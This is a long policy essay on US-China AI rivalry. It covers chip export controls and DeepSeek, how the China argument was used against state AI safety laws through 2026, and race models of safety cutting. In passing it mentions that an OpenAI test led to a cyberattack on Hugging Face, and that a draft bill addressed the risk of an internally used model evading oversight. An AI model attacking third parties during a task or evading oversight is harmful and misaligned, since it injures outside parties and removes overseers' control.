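By 2026 Liang was cautiously optimistic about training on Huawei chips, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which analyses the leaked minutes. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its new Ascend 950s, which together have about the processing power of 8,000 H100s, four times that of the cluster that trained V3. Liang reportedly added that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably Nvidia chips that American rules bar from China. He said that DeepSeek bought from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If so, DeepSeek chose to accept some of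 the trouble with Ascend, and the controls are only partly to blame for it.

Other companies may be further along. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

### What a small gap in scores leaves out

Chinese models are only months behind, which is compatible with the United States having between five and twenty times as much compute. A benchmark score measures one finished model, and making that model takes only part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the rest between research and inference.

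Inference can easily need more than training. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, a third as many as training it. A model has therefore used as much compute for its users as for its training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on as much text as V3, that is:

3 × 14.8 trillion ≈ 44 trillion tokens

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash handled nearly twice that many in 30 days on OpenRouter alone, although it could reuse stored work for many of them. A company with few chips can train an excellent model and still be unable to serve it to many people. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That is consistent with a limited capacity to serve users, but low prices and weak demand for paid software in China could also explain much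 of the difference.

Developers use compute for research before the final training run begins. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the House science committee that this research included hundreds of experiments for V3. A developer at the frontier has to spend compute on many ideas that fail. One that follows a few months later can read papers, study released models and, in some cases, train on their answers, so it already knows roughly what will work. Staying close behind therefore takes much less compute than taking the lead.

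The controls could therefore be leaving Chinese companies with fewer users and experiments, and delaying them somewhat, without opening a wide gap between the best models. This seems the most likely explanation for the period up to late 2026. If so, the benchmark gap understates the effect of the controls, particularly if AI systems start to do much of the research themselves and progress depends more directly on how many of them a company can run.

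### China without the controls

A rough calculation gives some idea of what the controls cost. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban of April 2025, worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Suppose the same buyers had been free to buy H200s, which have the processing power of an H100, at $30,000 each:

$18 billion / $30,000 = 600,000 H100-equivalents

They would have had 380,000 more, equal to about a fifth of all the AI compute in China at the end of 2025. They lost less for inference, because the H20 has fast memory. The difference could be much larger over a longer period. CFR calculates that three million H200s would exceed what China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

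Estimates of how much the controls slowed Chinese AI are weak because much else would have been different without them. TSMC could not have made hundreds of thousands of extra H200s at short notice, so Chinese buyers would have pushed up prices or taken chips that would otherwise have gone to American buyers. They would have had less reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and DeepSeek might have put less work into saving compute. Chinese companies might also have spent more on data centres if they could have filled them with the best chips. Alibaba's plan of February 2025 came to about $18 billion a year, a tenth of the average that the four largest American spenders planned for 2026, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that difference was due to the controls.

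Huawei obtained about $500 million of processor wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, which suggests that without any controls it would have openly ordered many more and sold better chips. Beijing might still have limited imports from Nvidia, as it did with the H20 and the H200 after Washington allowed them, although its distrust of American suppliers came partly from the controls.

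## How the China argument was used against AI safety laws

American officials cited the rivalry with China to justify restricting chip sales. From early 2025, they and the AI industry also cited it to oppose rules for American developers. In its simplest form, the China argument is that a given safety rule would slow American companies and so let China win. Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and Congress had never passed a safety law, so the only binding rules on the horizon were from the states. So over 2025, people making the argument complained less about rules in general and more about having fifty different sets of them. They asked for preemption, a federal law or action that blocks states from making or enforcing their own rules.

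### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025, two weeks after the market fall, Vice-President J. D. Vance spoke at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). His best-remembered line, quoted at the top of The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, was that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

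Vance's examples of bad regulation were the EU's Digital Services Act and its privacy law, the GDPR. In a separate passage, quoted in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for their armed forces, surveillance and propaganda. He didn't name China, and he didn't quite claim that safety rules would help it. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes him saying that not all safety concerns "go out the window". The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed.

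### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI made the full argument a month later, in response to the White House's request for comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages. He argued that states could enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones, so China would benefit from "regulatory arbitrage".

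Lehane was already using both forms of the argument. He objected to burdensome requirements as such and complained of a "patchwork", citing 781 AI bills state legislators had introduced that year. He proposed that developers share information about risks with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary" basis. In return, they would get protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. His example was SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed six months earlier.

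OpenAI was asking for relief from the state rules with nothing mandatory in their place, although one set of mandatory federal rules would also have dealt with the patchwork of state laws. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that that relief would take an act of Congress.

Just Security lists preemption among the main themes of the submissions, and Google also asked for it. Anthropic shared OpenAI's concern about China but did not ask for preemption. It wanted the government to test powerful models for national security risks and to tighten export controls.

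### The Senate hearing of 8 May 2025

R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, reported in *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) that the race with China had become the dominant concern about AI in Congress by the middle of that year. The Senate Commerce Committee called its 8 May hearing "Winning the AI Race". In his opening statement, transcribed in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Video Sen. Ted Cruz presiding over hearing with Sam Altman* (2025), the committee's chair, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, presented a choice between American freedom and Europe's "command and control". His own account, linked in Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), carried a headline claiming that Europe's approach "will cause China to win".

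Cruz objected to standards and official guidance as well as licences and fines. He called standards a code word for regulation and guidance documents "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists.

The main witness was OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Two years earlier he had urged senators to create an agency to license the most powerful models. This time, when Cruz asked what would happen if the United States adopted a European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He also said he could not see how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of state rules, and asked for one light federal framework. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) describes the lawmakers as "largely friendly and deferential". *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*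 (Lima-Strong, 2025) calls the executives' new position a notable shift.

The companies did not entirely agree when Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the industry needed NIST, the federal standards agency, to help develop standards. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three, from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft, said yes, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

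### The ten-year moratorium

Three days after the hearing, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The moratorium covered nearly every state law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

Supporters of the bill mostly argued against having a patchwork of state laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that a single national standard would end the chaos of 50 state laws and help America win the AI race. But the bill would have stopped states from enforcing their rules without creating a national standard to replace them.

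Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but requires each provision to affect federal money. Cruz therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband grants. By then 40 state attorneys general from both parties had objected, and 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had asked Senate leaders to remove it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the House bill, said she had not known the moratorium was in it and would have voted no if she had.

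Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a compromise with Cruz. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying that it could still let large technology companies exploit children and artists. Cruz blamed outside interests and said China and Newsom were among those who disliked the moratorium.

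In the early hours of 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, so the count overstates how many senators had opposed the idea from the start.

Semafor later wrote that internal Republican opposition had doomed the 2025 effort. Most of these Republicans did not deny that the United States was in a race with China, but the China argument did not address their distrust of large technology companies or the issues they cared about more: protecting children, performers' rights and the states' power to govern themselves.

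### The AI Action Plan

With the moratorium gone, the White House tried to use federal funding to discourage state AI rules. Its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published on 23 July 2025, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money and to avoid funding states whose rules were "burdensome". The plan also promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws, but it defined neither "burdensome" nor "prudent". It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, to look into whether state AI rules hindered the commission's work.

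A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) summed up this part of the plan as removing "onerous regulations that hinder America’s ability to lead". The plan was less hostile to safety than that summary suggests. It also called for more research on understanding and controlling AI systems and assigned CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, though neither measure put a duty on developers.

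At the launch Trump called for a single federal standard instead of 50 state ones. In September Michael Kratsios, his science and technology director, told Cruz's committee that the state laws were "anti-innovation" and that the administration did not believe in "allowing this patchwork to go forward". He added that the laws favoured big companies, which could afford to comply. Roll Call (2025) reported that Cruz did not explain at the hearing what a federal standard would contain.

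### California and New York

California was the main target of these complaints. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, had proposed a narrower bill, SB 53. It would require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. He dropped SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

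OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had made similar commitments to the federal government or under the EU's code of practice. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September. A week later, at a Politico summit in Washington, Cruz, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan and FCC chair Brendan Carr attacked California's AI rules and warned that such rules could weaken the United States in its race with China, according to Akin Gump's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025). Krishnan said the federal government did not want California setting rules for the whole country.

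Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 probably succeeded mainly because it was narrower: it mainly required documents and reports that leading developers already produced in some form. Anthropic's support also made it harder to present the bill as a threat to the industry. With no federal preemption law, critics in Washington could do little to stop it.

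In New York, the China argument was used against a lawmaker as well as his bill. In June 2025 the legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required safety plans and incident reports and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its sponsor in the Assembly, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress. In November he became the first announced target of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a campaign group that can raise and spend unlimited sums but cannot give to candidates). The group's leaders combined two earlier arguments, saying the RAISE Act was part of a patchwork of state laws that would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI leadership.

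Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's SB 53. The rewrite removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The industry had not stopped the law, but it had got a weaker one. Hochul responded to complaints about a patchwork of state laws by pointing to the act's similarity to California's, saying that the two states now had a common benchmark while the federal government lagged behind.

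### The defence bill and the December order

Congressional leaders meanwhile tried again to pass preemption, this time through the annual defence bill. In a social media post on 18 November, Trump demanded one federal standard and warned that without it "China will easily catch us in the AI race". He told Congress to put preemption in the defence bill or pass it separately.

The attempt to put preemption in the defence bill failed within two weeks. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters on 2 December that the bill "wasn’t the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Blackburn, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had opposed the plan, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a ‘fundamental infrastructure’ for every company*. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis,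 called stripping states of their power over AI a subsidy to big technology companies. The defence bill has to pass, which usually helps provisions attached to it, but here it gave negotiators good reason to leave out one that split their own party.

On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress and signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. The order also threatened states with the loss of some broadband grants. According to Fortune (2026), he reasoned that a clutter of state laws was too risky in the race with China. At the signing he said that Chinese companies needed approval from only one person, President Xi. The White House said it would not target state laws against fraud or those protecting consumers and children, the subjects on which Republicans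 had rebelled in July.

An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force that the Justice Department set up in January 2026 still had to persuade judges. SB 53 had taken effect on 1 January. Carr had argued that the FCC could help preempt state rules, but Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, replied that Congress had never given the FCC that power (Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026)). The order also did not deter Illinois, which had its own frontier safety law by June.

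### Preemption stalls again in 2026

Trump had also ordered his advisers to draft a federal law. In January, a White House official gave House members few details (Mollenkamp, *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*). In March, the White House released a framework that set out principles on subjects such as child safety and the cost of data centres, and called for Congress to preempt state AI laws. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, told NPR that a federal standard was better than a 50-state patchwork, but that this one did too little to hold companies accountable (Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026)).

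Republicans disagreed among themselves about whether to make platforms liable for harm to children, how to protect authors and artists, and what to do about data centres, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026). They also needed Democratic votes, because most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes and Republicans held 53 seats. One supporter of the White House plan put the China argument to Democrats by asking "why would they want China to win?" (Politico's *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026)).

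The administration used the December order to put pressure on Congress, but the order did not win lawmakers over and seems to have lost the administration votes. Politico reported complaints that the White House was ignoring bipartisan interest in regulation, and some technology lobbyists thought the order had made a compromise harder to reach.

### A weaker review of new models

The argument had more effect on Trump's own policy. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that by May 2026 officials were considering a formal government review of new AI models. Trump had revoked Biden's testing requirements more than 15 months earlier. The version officials drafted was voluntary, but Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. "We’re leading China, we’re leading everybody," he told reporters, and he did not want to get in the way of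 that lead (Newsday).

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. It asks developers to give the government early access to their models, with the review period shortened from 90 days to 30 (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)). Companies had lobbied for a lighter order, so the China argument may not have been decisive, but it was the reason Trump gave. The argument had repeatedly failed to persuade Congress and the states, but the order needed only Trump's approval, and he already believed it.

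### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

Two days later, a bipartisan House group led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that offered federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. For three years, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have blocked state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish how they assessed and managed catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company would evade oversight. Fines would have reached $1 million a day.

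In their statements, both sponsors now used American leadership as a reason to have federal rules. Obernolte promised continued leadership, and Trahan said the bill would let the United States set the global standard.

Safety groups still objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", though the bill did not distinguish between federalizing laws and preempting them. Carson's group had already been running ads against preemption in Trahan's home state.

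| Proposal in 2026 | Duties on developers | Effect on state laws | Outcome by the November election |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Principles, with few details | Preemption of laws at odds with White House policy | Stalled |
| Great American AI Act, June | Public risk plans, with fines of up to $1 million a day | Three-year block on laws about developing models | Discussion draft only |
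| FRONTIER Act, July | Risk assessments, independent audits, incident reports | Uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork | Introduced in the House |
| Senate draft, September | Duty to design against catastrophic risks, with federal power to block a release | Override of state AI laws | No committee vote |

Obernolte, Trahan and four others proposed the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte saying it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States the global leader in AI. Cruz had told the May 2025 hearing that those two aims were nearly opposites.

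### The autumn turn

Events over the summer made it harder to call safety rules a distraction. In July, an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. Gold (2026) wrote in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that his warning had jolted some lawmakers awake.

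In March 2025 Lehane signed OpenAI's submission, which counted the burden of state laws on American companies as an advantage for China. On 9 September 2026 he announced that OpenAI now wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would work for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities" (LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). OpenAI also said it would support state laws that strengthened AI safety more broadly.

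Cruz also changed his position, though by less. He worked with Majority Leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would let the government block the release of an unsafe model, a decision the developer could challenge in court. This was fairly close to the prior approval he had warned against in 2025. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that negotiators were still arguing about how much power the government should have and who would run the safety tests. The draft also overrode state AI laws, so it still addressed the complaint about a patchwork of state rules, even though the people who made that complaint had dropped much of their opposition to regulation.

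A coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wanted mandatory standards set by the government, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further than federal law. They wrote that Congress should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). Hawley, who had opposed preemption twice in 2025, demanded answers from Altman about the Hugging Face attack and called OpenAI's conduct "reckless".

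By the end of the month the Senate talks had stopped. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). California had kept legislating, and Newsom signed two more bills, one to designate independent organisations that will assess new frontier models and one to register AI auditors.

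### Leading the Future and the midterms

The November elections were the first real test of the industry's political money. Leading the Future started in August 2025, with the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among its main backers. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, and another $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. She says the group believes that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state laws.

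Its network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered: the Senate race in South Carolina and House races in Montana and North Carolina. It won mostly in safe seats. Gage, who runs a research institute, counts $27.9 million of spending by industry-backed AI super PACs and $44.4 million by groups that wanted stricter rules. The winners on the other side included Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, who won a House seat with support from a network that Anthropic had helped to fund.

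These results are weak evidence of what voters thought of the China argument, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and most of the industry-backed candidates who lost were Republicans. The Republicans backed by the Anthropic-funded network also did badly. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since people may care about an issue without it changing whom they vote for.

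The election results matter more for Congress. Hashim expected members to fear the industry's money less and the new majority to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act within months. In Hashim's view, the bill would require testing and approval of the most powerful models and have narrower preemption. Democrats looked likely to hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. According to LaCasse, House Democrats had begun preparing before the election to set up a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber.

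Trump would still have to sign any such bill, and six months earlier he had held up a voluntary review because he feared losing the US lead over China. Leading the Future finished the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and said it would return in 2028.

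## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead

Written out in full, the China argument depends on five claims:

1. The United States and China are in a race that one of them will win.
2. The American lead is narrow.
3. Safety rules slow developers down materially.
4. China will not restrain itself.
5. Losing the race would be worse than the risk that the rules reduce.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. A senator who believes the United States is in an AI race with China can still support a law like SB 53 if it costs developers very little, and one who thinks safety rules are expensive might accept them if China adopted similar ones.

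### A race with a finishing line

The argument that the race can have a winner depends on better models accelerating the research that produces still better ones. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody can close it. Anthropic also argues that democracies should lead because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI.

Without that feedback, it is unclear what anyone would gain by winning the race. Countries that adopted electricity a few years late still got most of its benefits.

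American and Chinese companies are competing, but the claim that their governments are racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is more doubtful. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, called the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. Abiri (2025) cites that paper in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* when arguing that the race narrative survives because it suits companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

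In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) examined the dangers of both race rhetoric and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater risk of conflict. Talk of a race can also help start one. If the United States cuts off China's supply of chips and calls for a new Manhattan Project, China has more reason to begin a crash programme of its own.

### What Beijing wants from AI

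The blogger Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow" in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He says Beijing expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it accepts models a year or two behind the American ones and tries to win by using them more widely, in factories, robots and weapons. Alexander says he bases this mostly on personal conversations, so it is not strong evidence by itself.

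Official policy also suggests that China is focused more on adopting AI than on sprinting for superintelligence. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In November 2026, China reportedly left hundreds of thousands of American H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, which a government in an all-out sprint for superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

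Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alexander describes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as an exception who believes in superintelligence, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards it. The government could also change its priorities in less time than it takes to build chip factories. For now, the evidence suggests that the government mainly wants AI to be widely used, while a few companies want to build something much more powerful.

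Safety laws for frontier models barely affect how schools, factories and hospitals use AI. If the race between the United States and China is mostly about using AI, those laws are a minor factor in it.

### A short lead that has lasted

Most estimates put Chinese models four to eight months behind American ones. People who oppose safety rules argue that this lead is too short to allow any delay. Abiri argues that if capabilities spread within months, any time gained by dropping the rules is soon lost too. He cites a performance gap that fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, but such percentages are hard to interpret.

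The estimates in months support him only partly, because American companies have kept renewing their short lead. If they can keep doing so, the effect of a safety rule depends on how long it delays them, and a rule that delays them by a week shortens the lead by about a week.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act cost

Alexander lists what California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball would ask of the largest developers:

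- publish the document that sets out what their models may and may not do
- write a safety policy and publish it
- not retaliate against employees who report violations of it
- test whether their models could hack critical infrastructure, create biological weapons or cause other mass casualties
- tell the government if the answer is yes
- tell the government if something of this kind actually happens during testing

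He bases his estimate of the tests' cost on two non-profits that do similar work, METR and Apollo Research, whose budgets he estimates at $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries, he assumes a large developer would spend $25 million. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a total of 1%. He adds another 1% for outside audits and location checks on chips, the rules he expected next.

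Alexander credits the United States with ten times China's compute. If rules make training 2% more expensive, that lead becomes:

10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8

He also equates a tenfold compute advantage with one to two years. If each doubling of compute buys the same amount of time, the 2% costs:

log(1.02) / log(10) × 1 to 2 years ≈ 3 to 6 days

| Increase in training cost | Tenfold lead becomes | Time lost |
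|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (tests alone) | 9.99 | 4–8 hours |
| 2% (Alexander's total) | 9.8 | 3–6 days |
| 10% | 9.1 | 15–30 days |
| 100% | 5 | 4–7 months |

On these assumptions, rules would have to roughly double the cost of training to erase a lead of four to seven months. The weakest assumption is probably the cost of training GPT-6. If a training run cost only $1 billion, $25 million of tests would add 2.5%, which would still shorten the lead by only four to eight days.

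Waiting periods could shrink the lead much more than this. Nothing on Alexander's list makes a developer wait before releasing a model, but the voluntary federal review of June 2026 allows 30 days, and an earlier draft allowed 90. Ninety days would be a large part of a lead of four to eight months. But a developer can train its next model while it waits, so the wait delays customers' access more than it delays research.

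Critics of state laws worry more about small companies and conflicting rules. City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, counted more than 1,000 pending state and local AI proposals in July 2025 and cited a survey that found 57 definitions of AI in state proposals. It warned that small companies would struggle with contradictory requirements. Most bills never become law, but the complaint has some merit. When Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed his state's 2024 AI act, he said it would create "a complex compliance regime".

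Alexander agrees about Colorado's law, which requires any institution that makes decisions with AI to assess the AI every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. The burden falls on thousands of businesses, schools and hospitals that use AI, and he thinks China has its best chance of winning in the use of AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of very rich companies, and New York rewrote its act to resemble California's. The complaint about small companies is therefore a reason to change laws like Colorado's, but a poor reason to block SB 53.

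*Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) replies that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs cope with local regulation, and that AI companies already comply with stricter EU rules. This argument is convincing for Google but less so for a start-up with ten employees.

The prediction that stricter rules would follow was right. By autumn 2026, California had a law on independent assessors, Amodei had published an essay alongside Anthropic's bill on testing frontier models, and senators were drafting legislation to let the federal government block releases. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Amodei went further in September and called for slowing frontier development itself, with support from Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk.

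Alexander's 2% figure does not cover a slowdown. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months. The numbers are illustrative, but a country that alone accepted a delay of around four years would lose its lead. The risk of losing the lead to China is a strong argument against an American slowdown that China does not join, but a weak one against SB 53.

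### How racing lowers safety

The standard model of why competitors cut corners comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

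A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The higher *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by cutting corners.

Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows how capable it is. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *µ*, and each extra win is worth *e* × *s*. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

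*e* × *s* / *µ* = 1 / (number of teams)

*s* = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5

The chance of disaster is therefore 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, half of what each would get if both took full precautions.

Suppose both teams know their capabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing a little under 0.2, and with *e* = 1 a small chance of safe success is better than losing. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, the size of its lead, before its rival gives up. The chance of disaster is then 70%. With a lead of only 0.1, it would be 90%. In this model, a wider lead leaves more room for precautions, so people who worry about safety have a reason to support chip controls.

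The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities:

| Set-up | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

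More teams, more enmity between them and more information generally raise the risk. But adding teams can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners on safety.

The result on information depends on teams choosing their safety level once and never reacting to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time. Openness helps, because a company that holds back can respond if its rival speeds up. When companies can hide new capabilities until release, one that secretly speeds up gains a larger lead before anyone notices, and restraint is harder to sustain. This model is probably the better guide, because real companies and governments do react to each other.

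Much of the pressure on American developers to move fast comes from other American developers, and a federal rule could ease it without China's help. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, does little to ease that pressure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan notes that the accord commits the companies to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so each still gains as much as before by going faster.

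### Whether China would hold back

AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports an interview in which Vice President Vance was unsure whether the United States would pause AI development even if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. That is a reasonable worry about a pause, but it has little bearing on SB 53, since publishing a safety plan is useful whatever China does.

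Armstrong and colleagues did not calculate what happens if only one team takes full precautions, but their assumptions are enough to do so. In the case with two equal teams, suppose that team A publicly commits to a safety level of 1. If team B chooses safety level *s*, it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2. It does best by maximising *s* × (1 − *s*²/2), which puts *s* at about 0.82.

| | A wins the race | A's expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
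|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 50% | 0.25 | 50% |
| A takes full precautions, B does not react | 12.5% | 0.125 | 44% |
| A takes full precautions, B does what is best for itself | 33% | 0.33 | 12% |
| Both take full precautions | 50% | 0.50 | 0% |

If B carries on as before, A gives up most of its chance of winning and the risk hardly falls, as the China argument predicts. But B has good reason to take more care, because it no longer needs to cut as many corners to win and a disaster would hurt it too. If it does, A wins less often but is better off overall. Gan's model is less encouraging. When one company holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, and its restraint achieves much less than a rule for all companies.

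Fudenberg and Koh find that rivals race when getting ahead of safety research carries little danger and hold back when the danger is high. In between, either can happen. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a simple game where players always act safely or always unsafely. With its invented payoffs, both outcomes are stable when the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%. In that middle range, the result depends on what each side expects the other to do, so telling everyone that China will never hold back could make China less likely to do so.

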